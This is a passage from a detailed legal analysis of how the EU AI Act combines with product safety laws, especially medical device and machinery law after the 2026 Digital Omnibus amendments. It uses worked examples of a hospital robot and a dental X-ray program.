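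The manufacturer's intention can also keep a product out of the stricter regime. BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system for recording the body's electrical signals. Its competitor Brain Products, whose similar system for clinical use had a CE marking under medical device law, argued that ActiveTwo needed one too because doctors could use it for diagnosis. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), BioSemi stated on its website and in promotional material that the product was not designed or intended for diagnosing or treating disease. The Court of Justice ruled that the medical devices directive covered only products whose manufacturer intended a medical use, as Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Case C-219/11* reports.

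A product's capabilities were therefore not enough to bring it under device law. The general safety regulation instead covers products likely to reach consumers, whatever the maker intended. A company that sold a patient-lifting robot as a "general handling machine" might avoid device law if its claims were consistent, but machinery law would still apply, as would the general regulation if consumers were likely to use the robot.

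Medicines and medical devices are harder to tell apart. Gynocaps, a capsule of lactobacillus bacteria for correcting bacterial imbalances, had been sold in Finland since 1984. From 2006 its maker, Laboratoires Lyocentre, sold it there as a CE-marked medical device, and it was also sold as a device in Austria, Spain, Italy and France. In 2008 the Finnish medicines authority decided that it was a medicine. EU Law Radar's *Case C-109/12, Lyocentre* frames the resulting question as whether a product can be a device in several member states and a medicine in another.

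The EU Court of Justice held in 2013 that one country can classify a product as a medicine even if another treats it as a medical device, since neither the medical devices directive nor the EU code on medicines rules this out, as LexBlog explains. The national authority must use the procedures in device law before it reclassifies a CE-marked product. The Court left national courts to decide whether two products with the same substance and function could be classified differently within one country, according to FDAnews' *EU Borderline Product Decision Cements Challenges for Devicemakers*. Finland could apply the stricter medicines rules, but France and Spain did not have to follow, so patients taking the same capsule could have different protection depending on the country.

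Under Article 2(2) of the EU medicines directive (2001/83), a doubtful product that fits the definitions of both a medicine and a medical device counts as a medicine (Simmons & Simmons, *CJEU Rules on Medical Devices with Reversible Molecular Interactions*). In a January 2023 case about nasal drops, the Court of Justice held that this rule covers both medicines that act on the body in certain ways and products that the seller merely presents as treating or preventing disease (Baker McKenzie, *The Court of Justice of the European Union on the distinction*).

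A more recent case concerned D-mannose, a substance that people take against bladder infections. It attaches to *E. coli* bacteria in urine and stops them from sticking to the bladder wall. According to Mondaq's *New CJEU Ruling on the Borderline Between Medicinal Products and Medical Devices*, the manufacturer called this a mechanical or physical effect, which would make the product a device. An industry association called it pharmacological, which would make the product a medicine that needs authorisation. Two German courts agreed with the association before the case reached the Court of Justice. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 13 March 2025* (2025), the Court ruled that a substance can have a pharmacological effect even if it binds to bacteria only reversibly. The Court drew on the EU's non-binding guidance about borderline products, so similar guidance, such as the Blue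 Guide, can also influence judgments.

The rule on doubtful products comes closer to maximum assurance than either of the two displacement clauses, because it puts a product under the regime that requires authorisation before sale. But it applies one whole regime instead of the stricter requirement for each hazard. That works better for a capsule than for a robot, which could lose the only rules that cover some of its hazards.

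Neither Article 9 of the machinery regulation nor Article 2 of the general safety regulation includes a rule for doubtful cases. If the authorities cannot agree whether a vague clause in another law covers the electric blanket's learned behaviour, nothing in Article 2 expressly tells them to choose the stricter answer. Their best argument for choosing it is probably that they must apply the general regulation with "due account of the precautionary principle", under which doubts about a product's effect on health are a reason for protective measures.

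## How does the EU AI Act combine with the laws on particular products?

How the AI Act combines with a product law depends on where that law appears in Annex I, the act's list of product laws. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. The maker of a high-risk product under one of these laws must comply with both that law and the AI Act. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. The AI Act's requirements do not apply to these products until the EU has written them into the product law. Much of the current wording comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

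### When a product's AI is high-risk

Sections A and B of Annex I matter only for high-risk AI. Under Article 6(1), AI connected with a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law (or is itself such a product, as diagnostic software can be) and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, meaning the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, decides the intended purpose, but the failure condition applies whatever that purpose is. The hospital robot's vision system meets both conditions.

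Legislators rewrote this definition in 2026 because the old one left providers unsure and risked covering too many systems. The exclusion for convenience and efficiency software in Article 6(1a) also covers AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose the robot's route planner exists only to save time. Article 6(1a) keeps it out of the high-risk class if its worst mistake is a longer trip, but Article 6(1b) brings it back in, however the maker labels it, if it could send the robot down a ramp too steep for its brakes with a patient aboard.

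A manufacturer therefore has to study how its software can fail as well as what it is for. In a heavy machine, almost any program could contribute to an injury, and the regulation sets no minimum probability. Disputes will probably be about how remote a danger must be to stop counting. Article 6(1b) also mentions only health and safety, although the definition in Article 3(14) includes property. A convenience feature that could at worst scrape the hospital's walls therefore seems to fall outside Article 6(1b).

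The robot's maker is usually responsible for complying with the AI Act, even if another company built the vision system. Under Article 25(3), the maker of a Section A product counts as the provider of its AI safety component if the AI reaches users under the maker's name (marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Article 25(4) requires the maker and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply.

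### What Section A and Section B change

Eleven laws remain in Section A now that machinery has left it. For high-risk AI in products covered by these laws, the AI Act provides all four parts of a safety guarantee. It sets requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must prove compliance through a conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, and it faces penalties for breaking the rules.

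Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. AI in an aircraft can therefore be high-risk even though the act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight do not bind its maker. The act's rules on monitoring, incident reports and penalties do not apply either. Legislators combined this exclusion by scope clause with instructions for filling the gap.

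Those instructions are in Articles 102 to 109, which amend eight product laws so that the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. This duty is fairly weak, since the Commission could consider a requirement and then write a softer one. There is also no common deadline. In a recital to the 2026 regulation, legislators wrote that the sectoral acts would incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". But the Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028.

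The new Article 60a lets member states allow makers of Section B products to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale, to check it against the AI Act's requirements. A carmaker could therefore test a system against requirements that do not yet bind the company. The state must first notify the Commission of its framework, and the maker must agree a testing plan with the national authority.

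The hospital robot falls under laws from both sections, because it is a medical device with a radio (Section A) and also a machine (Section B). Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts the robot from most of the AI Act, as it does any product under a Section B law. Article 8(2), however, makes the provider responsible for every applicable requirement when a product falls under both the AI Act and a Section A law. The 2026 regulation has no express rule for choosing between the two articles. The better reading is probably that the AI Act still applies to the robot as a medical device, because legislators decided to keep medical devices in Section A, and it would be strange if a device were exempt just because it is also a machine.

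### How Section A products avoid duplicate work

For Section A products, legislators mostly kept both sets of requirements and tried to reduce the work of proving compliance. Article 8(2) lets providers put their AI tests, reports and documents into the files and procedures that product law already requires. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation. Article 9(10) lets providers combine the AI Act's risk management with the risk management they do under other EU laws, and Article 17(3) allows something similar for quality management.

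Even when a maker keeps one file for both laws, the tests that satisfy one may not satisfy the other. Suppose the robot's maker drives it at a test dummy ten times and records the stopping distances for its medical device file. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Ten good stops may be weak evidence of how often the vision system misses a person in poor light, so the maker might still need thousands of test images to satisfy the AI Act.

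Most of these options were in the original AI Act, but companies have hesitated to use them. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a negotiating paper for the national governments that make up the Council, attributes this to uncertainty about how the provisions work in practice. The Commission must now publish guidelines on these provisions by 1 August 2027.

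Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law, and that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For the robot, a notified body for medical devices would examine the lifting arm and the vision system in one assessment. It would also check the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, a check that legislators added in 2026 as a technical correction. Parts of the act's own assessment procedure also apply, including rules that let the notified body see training data and ask for more tests.

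The sectoral procedure prevails even when the same AI appears in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses that are high-risk in themselves. For example, a medical device that also recognises emotions would go through the medical device procedure. Lex specialis, the principle that the more specific law prevails, applies only to the procedure here, and the AI Act's requirements still apply in full.

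A single assessment protects patients only if the assessors understand AI. Article 43(3) lets notified bodies for Section A laws assess AI as well, if an authority has already checked that they meet certain AI Act criteria, such as independence and technical competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, their interim power to assess AI lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the product-related rules apply. It may mainly be useful to manufacturers that want an early assessment.

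Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The AI Act keeps this option, but only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Council of the European Union explained during the negotiations that whether a product law requires third-party assessment matters for classifying the AI as high-risk, but the manufacturer can still use any other route that law offers. A product can therefore be high-risk even if no outside body examines it.

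Most of those standards do not exist yet. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Quality management is not among the requirements that the standards must cover for self-assessment. Unless the other standards or common specifications arrive in time, manufacturers that now assess their own products by following standards will need a notified body for those that contain high-risk AI.

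Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations, without undue delay, for documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law jointly. One such document could describe a single test programme for a medical robot's accuracy and collision safety. The documents need not all be harmonised standards, and those that are not would give no presumption of conformity. According to a recital, the documents should build on harmonised standards that the EU has already published, so they will probably come later than the AI standards.

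Article 28(8) reduces the work of notified bodies. It allows a single application where the product law provides for one. A body that already holds designations under several Section A laws also needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and its AI designation then covers all of them. But a body with experience of lifts and medical devices might know much more about AI in one than in the other. A new Annex XIV partly addresses this problem by requiring bodies to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. It has codes for each product law and for types of technology. A body assessing the hospital robot would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images and video.

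### The equivalence clause

Article 2(13), which legislators added in 2026, can switch off AI Act requirements for Section A products. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

- The Section A law has a requirement or obligation that protects "health, safety or fundamental rights" at least as well as the AI Act provision does.
- Limiting the AI Act provision does not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

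The first condition compares individual requirements, so strict rules on electric shock can't make up for weak rules on detecting people, as they could if each law were given a total score. The word "or" in this condition may create a loophole. Suppose medical device law had rules on training data that protected patients' safety as well as the AI Act does, but ignored discrimination. A manufacturer could argue that equal protection of safety is enough to meet the first condition. The second condition would still not be met, because patients would lose a check for bias.

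The second condition would be risky on its own, because someone could read "overall" as allowing a loss of protection in one place if there is a gain in another. The first condition makes that harder, so each condition limits the other's weakness if the Commission applies both strictly.

The clause covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain the technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. It also covers Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management, keeping documents and logs, corrective action, cooperation with authorities, and the duties of importers and distributors. When the clause removes a requirement, it can therefore also remove some of the proof of compliance and some of the follow-up after sale. It does not cover conformity assessment, the provider's post-market monitoring system, the reporting of serious incidents, or penalties.

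AI Act penalties can still disappear indirectly. If the Commission switches off the rule on human oversight for some devices, their makers no longer have that duty under the AI Act, so only the penalties in medical device law remain. Neither condition mentions sanctions. In the Lidl pasta case, two laws with broadly similar obligations had very different fines, and the AI Act and medical device law could differ in the same way. The Commission could count sanctions as part of the overall level of protection, but a manufacturer could reply that the first condition concerns only requirements and obligations.

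Manufacturers cannot invoke the clause themselves. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the AI systems, the requirements, the conditions and the extent of each limitation. Each act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. If the Commission notified an act on the last day, the act could enter into force between November 2027 and February 2028, leaving manufacturers six to nine months before the product-related rules apply.

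Article 2(13) provides that requirements "may be limited", but it also obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts by a fixed date, which puts some pressure on it to limit some of them. The better reading is that the two conditions still apply, so the Commission has no power to limit an AI Act article if no product law protects as well. Manufacturers, however, may read the obligation as a promise that some requirements will go.

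The table classifies the mechanisms by doctrine.

| Provision | Effect | Doctrine | Part of the guarantee it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(2), for Section B | Leaves AI requirements to the product law | Exclusion by scope clause | All four parts, until the product law has replacements |
| Article 8(2) | Requires compliance with both laws, with shared tests and documents | Cumulative application | Form of the proof |
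| Article 43(3) | Replaces the AI Act's procedure with the sectoral one | Cumulative application for requirements, lex specialis for procedure | Who checks, and how |
| Article 28(8) | Merges the approval of assessors | Cumulative application | Supervision of the proof |
| Article 40(2) | Provides for joint standards | Cumulative application | Form of the proof |
| Article 2(13) | Switches off AI requirements that a product law matches | Equivalence clause | Requirements, some proof and some follow-up |

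No provision in the table explicitly applies maximum assurance, but Article 2(13) should come close if the Commission's comparisons are correct. A product rule replaces an AI requirement only if it is at least as protective. If the product rule is weaker, both apply.

### How legislators reached the compromise

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 mainly concerned timing and paperwork. It would have delayed the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, starting them once the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described the proposal as a response to specific implementation problems.

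The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus proposal on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Parliament turned the proposal into a dispute about the structure of the AI Act. It wanted to delete Section A of Annex I and move all its laws to Section B, replacing cumulative application with an exclusion for every product law on the list.

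National governments did not support this. The Council of the European Union warned that the move would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", and that governance would differ from sector to sector. Section B supports the warning, because Article 2(2) removes the AI Act's requirements at once, while most product laws set no deadline for replacing them. Parliament could have met that objection by setting a firm deadline for each law, as legislators later did for machinery.

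On 17 April the Council presidency suggested a package of five parts:

- an equivalence clause;
- guidelines on combining procedures;
- a narrower definition of a safety component;
- a rule that providers need not identify risks that their AI's intended purpose clearly does not pose;
- confirmation that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment.

The presidency also asked governments how much further they would go if Parliament refused. One option would add work on joint standards, and another would move some laws, such as the one on machinery, to Section B.

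Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April but did not reach a deal. They had already agreed on the postponement and its dates, according to Conventus Law, but the talks broke down over conformity assessment for AI in Annex I products. Parliament wanted to move some or all Section A products closer to purely sectoral rules, and Germany supported this.

The deal of 7 May combined the two approaches. Machinery moved to Section B, and the other laws stayed in Section A. The deal included the joint standards and most of the Council's package, but it left Article 9 on risk management unchanged, without adding the proposed rule on risks that need not be identified. The final equivalence clause is broader than the April draft, which covered only Articles 9 to 15. It also covers Articles 17 to 25 and has a deadline. Under the April draft, the Commission would have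 acted through implementing acts, which a committee of national experts oversees. The final clause uses delegated acts, which Parliament can block.

The day after the deal to simplify the AI Act, the lawyer Wery (2026) listed the removal of double regulation among its main points in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*. This is more accurate for machinery than for the other products. Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts with high-risk AI must still meet two sets of requirements, and how much of the overlap disappears depends on the delegated acts.

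The recitals also differ on how much the laws overlap. In one, legislators wrote that the AI Act complements the Annex I laws "without duplicating them". In others, they accepted that a product law may already provide the same protection as the AI Act, and that the machinery and AI rules might overlap. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, so a manufacturer and an authority that disagree about a delegated act could each find support in them.

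On 16 June the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text, which replaced its amendments of 26 March. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July.

### When the rules apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 regulation enters into force, and the AI Act's amendments to Section B laws apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining AI Act and sectoral procedures |
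| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts under the equivalence clause |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under Section A laws to apply for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products, and the new AI requirements in machinery law must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

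The original AI Act would have applied the product-related rules from 2 August 2027, so manufacturers gained a year. Some gained much more, because under Article 111(2) the act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A recital extends this exemption to later units of the same model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028 can go on selling identical units afterwards without any of the new obligations.

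A hospital robot first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without an AI Act assessment, although medical device law would still apply. If the maker intended it for public authorities, it would have to comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, and lawyers may disagree about whether a public hospital counts as one. The exemption also gives the maker a reason not to update an old vision system, because redesigning it to detect patients more reliably could count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the AI Act.

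## What applies to AI in medical devices?

The maker of a medical device with high-risk AI must comply with both EU device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation and a parallel regulation for in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body, such as blood. The main official explanation of how these laws combine with the AI Act is a June 2025 FAQ (AIB 2025-1, MDCG 2025-6), endorsed by two groups of national representatives, the Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). MDCG (2025) and the Board describe a "simultaneous and complementary application" of the laws. Their reason is that device law deals with the risks of software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

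The FAQ relies on the Blue Guide's general rule that a product must comply with every applicable act. Device law takes precedence over the AI Act only for the assessment procedure, under Article 43(3) of the act. One website that reposts the FAQ adds a list of key points, including a claim that the more specific regulation takes precedence where requirements overlap. The FAQ contains no such rule, and a manufacturer that trusted the list might stop following the AI Act's rules on training data, thinking device law had replaced them.

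The FAQ is not binding, and the EU's 2026 amendments have made parts of it out of date. It gives 2 August 2027 as the start date for the rules on AI in products, which is now a year too early. It also treats every unit sold as a separate product, which does not fit the new exemption for later units of an old model.

### Which devices contain high-risk AI

Device law sorts most devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and in vitro diagnostic devices into Classes A to D. A table in the FAQ shows which classes meet the AI Act's conditions. The version below assumes that the AI is a safety component or is itself a medical device.

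| Device | Does a notified body take part? | Is the AI high-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, unless sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose that device law covers anyway, such as coloured contact lenses | Yes, except non-invasive ones in Class I | Yes, with the same exception |
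| In vitro, Class A, not sterile | No | No |
| In vitro, Class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| In vitro, Class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a hospital makes and uses itself | No | No |

Most medical AI is in Class IIa or B or above, according to the MDCG, so most of it is high-risk. For a sterile Class I device, the notified body checks only how the manufacturer achieves and maintains sterility, but that is enough to make an AI safety component in the device high-risk. The 2026 exception for checks unrelated to health or safety probably does not apply, because sterility concerns health.

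Hospital-made devices are a more serious gap. If a hospital trains its own program to find tumours on scans and meets the conditions in device law, no notified body is involved and the program is not high-risk, but a company that sold an identical program would have to meet the AI Act's full requirements. The conditions limit the gap somewhat. Among other things, the hospital must not transfer the device to another organisation and must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. The MDCG and the Board acknowledge the inherent risks and promise further guidance. An in-house program may still be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients.

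A high-risk label under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under device law. Device law sets the class first, and the class helps determine whether the AI is high-risk. A Class IIa program therefore stays in Class IIa, with the checks that device law prescribes for that class. If the AI Act could raise the class, nearly every AI device would move up regardless of how much harm it could do, and device law would no longer distinguish a program that finds tooth decay from one that controls a ventilator.

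If legislators moved a type of software from Class IIa to Class I, its AI would normally stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, even if the Act itself did not change.

### A device that is also a machine

Under Article 1(12) of the Medical Devices Regulation, a device that is also a machine must meet the essential health and safety requirements of machinery law where a hazard relevant to that law exists. This applies to the extent that those requirements are more specific than the device requirements on design and manufacture. The more specific requirements therefore add to the device requirements, whereas under lex specialis they would normally displace the more general ones.

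Suppose the hospital robot lifts patients with a wire rope. Its maker must then meet both the general device requirement and the more detailed machinery rules on lifting. Device law requires protection against mechanical risks such as instability and moving parts, but gives no figures. Machinery law generally requires a wire rope to hold at least five times its maximum working load, or ten times if it lifts people. If the robot's rope has a maximum working load of 200 kilograms, it must hold at least 2,000.

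Article 1(12) brings in machinery law's requirements but does not mention its procedures for proving compliance. On the natural reading, the maker puts the rope calculation in its device file, and whoever assesses the device also assesses the rope. The robot's device class therefore determines who does the assessment. Ordinary powered patient hoists are generally in Class I, which the manufacturer assesses alone. A robot that also monitored the patient's heartbeat during the transfer would be in Class IIa or higher and would need a notified body.

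The vision system's classification can differ between the two versions, which is odd because it keeps patients from hitting walls in both. In the heartbeat version, the vision system is high-risk and the AI Act applies directly, because device law is in Section A of Annex I. In the Class I version, device law requires no notified body, so the vision system is not high-risk by that route. Machinery law does require outside assessment of some machine-learning safety components, but Article 1(12) does not bring that procedure into device law. A lawyer could argue that the machinery procedure applies in its own right, and neither the clause nor the FAQ settles this.

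Machinery's move to Section B could also bring AI requirements into device law. From 20 January 2027, Article 1(12) refers to the new machinery regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation in time for 2 August 2028. If it puts them among the essential health and safety requirements, Article 1(12) will carry them into device law wherever they are more specific than the existing device rules. They usually will be, because device law does not explicitly address AI risks.

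The maker of the heartbeat version would then face two sets of AI requirements, one directly from the AI Act and one through machinery law. Article 1(12) would not remove the duplication, because it compares machinery requirements only with device requirements, not with those in the AI Act. The two sets should be similar, since both derive from the AI Act, but even small differences in wording could require more documents. For the Class I version, the machinery requirements might be the only AI-specific ones, and the maker would check its own compliance with them. If the Commission placed the AI rules elsewhere in machinery law, Article 1(12) would not apply to them.

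The laws can also work together, for example on how the robot stops. Machinery law requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The AI Act requires that people can halt a high-risk system in a safe state. The MDCG and the Board warn that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention at a critical moment if that would leave the patient at risk. So if a nurse presses the stop button during a lift, the robot should not leave the patient hanging in the air. It could lock its wheels, hold the patient steady and let the nurse lower the arm by hand, which would satisfy both laws and address the warning.

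### A diagnostic program from design to use

The combination of device law and the AI Act is easier to see in software, which has no mechanical parts. Suppose a company develops a program that marks possible tooth decay on X-rays and leaves the diagnosis to the dentist. Device law puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in Class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A missed cavity rarely causes serious harm, so we can assume the program is in Class IIa. Because the program is itself a device and a notified body must assess it, it is also a high-risk AI system. The company is the manufacturer under device law and the provider under the AI Act. The dental practice is the "deployer", the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

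The AI Act lists at least thirteen aspects that a quality management system must cover. A company that already runs such a system under device law can add the missing ones, such as data governance.

Device law requires the technical file to describe the software's architecture, its risk management and the clinical evidence that it works for the intended patients. The AI Act requires the same file to also cover the main design choices, the computing resources used and information about the data. The act distinguishes between training data, which the program learns from; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they keep for an independent evaluation before sale. If the company had used its test X-rays to tune the program, a high score on them would be weak evidence of how the program performs on new patients.

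Device law requires the company to evaluate the finished program with representative clinical data, and the AI Act also requires it to examine its training data for bias. If most of the training X-rays came from adults, for example, the program might overlook decay in children's teeth. A good clinical study with enough children would probably catch the problem, but checking the training data can reveal it before the study begins.

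A clinical investigation, which studies the program on patients, also counts as testing in real-world conditions under the AI Act, according to the MDCG and the Board. They say it is lawful if it follows device law's rules on such studies.

One notified body then assesses the program under device law's procedure. It audits the quality management system and checks the requirements of both laws, but it may not examine this program's file. For Class IIa, device law requires the body to examine the file of at least one representative device in each category before it issues a certificate, and the MDCG and the Board confirm that this sampling also applies to high-risk AI. If the company sells six similar dental programs, the body might examine one file at first and sample others in later years. The AI Act's own notified-body procedure requires an examination of each system's file. Both laws' requirements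 apply to all six programs, but under device law's procedure the evidence that some of them comply can go unexamined for years.

The company may want to retrain the program after sale. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A program that continues to learn can avoid this if the company specified the changes in advance and the notified body assessed them in the original assessment. The MDCG and the Board say that such planned changes should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either. For example, the plan could cover retraining for newer X-ray sensors and set minimum accuracy levels for every update, but it would not cover a later decision to use the program to detect oral cancer.

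After sale, device law requires the company to collect data on the program's performance and side effects and, for Class IIa, to update its periodic safety report at least every two years. The AI Act also requires it to examine, where relevant, how the program interacts with other AI systems, such as software that sharpens the X-rays before the program analyzes them. The company may include its AI monitoring in its existing device plan only if that gives an equivalent level of protection. The dental practice must also monitor the program in use and, where relevant, inform the company of what it finds.

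What the company must report depends on the type of harm, because Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits reports about medical devices to one kind of incident:

| What happens | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| The program may have contributed to a death or a serious decline in a patient's health | A serious incident under device law, within 15 days, or 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline |
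| Minor errors become significantly more frequent | A trend report under device law |
| The program breaches fundamental rights law, for example by discriminating against an ethnic group | A serious incident under the AI Act |

This avoids two reports about the same injury. It also requires the company to notice the discrimination, which may be hard because a dentist who overrules the program about one patient sees a single mistake. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many patients. The AI Act's logs and monitoring could supply the evidence, but only if they record enough about the patients, and data protection law may restrict what they record.

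### Should device law move to Section B?

The Commission has proposed to stop applying the AI Act directly to medical devices. Its December 2025 reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, would move both device regulations to Section B. Adopting it would reverse legislators' July 2026 decision to keep devices in Section A.

For the dental program, device law would still require clinical evidence, a notified body and incident reports, and would still impose penalties. The company would no longer have AI Act duties on training data, logs and human oversight, and the report on discrimination would disappear. The dental practice would also no longer have to monitor the program, which is a particular loss because device law mainly regulates manufacturers. These protections would return only as far as the EU wrote them into device law, and without a deadline like the one for machinery, that could take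 years.

The law might protect people better from the hospital robot than from the dental program during that period. If machinery law already contained AI requirements, Article 1(12) would bring them into device law, but only for devices that are also machines, so a program that reads X-rays would not get them.

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe supports handling AI requirements within device law and endorses Parliament's March 2026 plan to move all Section A laws to Section B. It argues that the specialised notified bodies that already assess devices should also handle the AI requirements, and that this need not weaken those requirements. It also warned that the omnibus could have stripped away AI-specific obligations in the name of simplification. In *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a commentary on the amendments, the Portuguese technology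 institute IPN likewise expected less overlap and legal uncertainty for manufacturers.

Article 43(3) already gives the assessment to device notified bodies, which weakens the argument about assessors. The main gain from Section B would be a single set of requirements with a single interpretation. That could help a lot in an industry where small and medium-sized companies make up around 90% of firms, according to the Commission's proposal as circulated by the Council of the EU. But MedTech Europe's promise that AI requirements would survive depends on the EU writing equally demanding ones into device law. Until then, manufacturers would know that AI rules were coming but not what they required, so legal uncertainty might grow.

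The TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection companies, whose members include notified bodies, warned in December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. In an earlier release, *Medizinprodukte*, it accused the Commission of abandoning the precautionary principle and objected to plans to abolish most unannounced audits. Its members have a financial interest in keeping these checks, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. If device law lost both AI requirements and independent checks, fewer outsiders would verify compliance with the remaining requirements, so those requirements would matter less.

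The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body representing consumers, workers and employers, adopted its opinion on the reform by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. It welcomed simplification but insisted on a high level of patient safety and trust in the regulatory system. That condition applies to the whole reform, and supporters of either section could claim to meet it.

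Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, it largely retained the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband warned about exemptions from the AI Act on the day of the vote. Together these suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it, but they do not establish the exact wording. The wording matters because a firm date for new AI requirements in device law, for example, would answer much of the criticism.

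The full Parliament has not yet voted on the reform, and the Council must also agree to it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December. Until a new law takes effect, devices stay in Section A. If they later move to Section B, any delegated acts on medical devices under Article 2(13), the AI Act's equivalence clause, would become pointless because that clause covers only Section A products. A manufacturer designing a device for sale in late 2028 has to plan for both outcomes. It is safer to document the training data now because those records are hard to reconstruct later.

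## How can one law be shown to protect as well as another?

Article 2(13), the AI Act's equivalence clause, contains no method for comparing AI requirements with product law. The Commission must adopt its delegated acts under the clause by 2 August 2027. It could compare the requirements one by one, the technical standards behind them, or how often people are harmed under each law.

### Comparing requirements one by one

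An assessor using this method splits an AI Act article into separate duties and, for each one, looks for a provision in product law that deals with the same hazard. A useful test is whether a product could fully comply with product law and still expose people to the harm the AI Act duty is meant to prevent.

Suppose the dental program that marks possible tooth decay on X-rays is tested in a clinical study of 500 patients with decay, 20 of whom belong to a small ethnic group. The study is representative, because the group makes up the same share of the population. If the program misses decay in 10% of other patients but 20% of this group, the study would find about four misses among the 20 instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI Act requires an examination of the training data, which would show whether the group barely appears in it. So although both laws call for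 representative data, they don't protect these patients equally.

Comparing headings instead of duties leads to mistakes. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) has a table comparing the AI Act with device law. In the row on human oversight, the device-law entry lists the manufacturer's accountability and oversight by notified bodies. But a notified body supervises a company, while human oversight under the AI Act means that a nurse can see the robot is about to make a mistake and stop it.

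Shared vocabulary causes similar trouble. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Early Feasibility Studies for Digital Health Technologies* reports that recent analyses have found the two laws misaligned on "user", "provider" and "risk". Both laws define risk, in nearly the same words, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but they differ on what counts as harm. MDCG also warns that the AI Act's "deployer" is not device law's "user". A duty to inform users means informing the nurse who operates the robot, while a duty to inform deployers means informing the hospital that decides whether to buy it.

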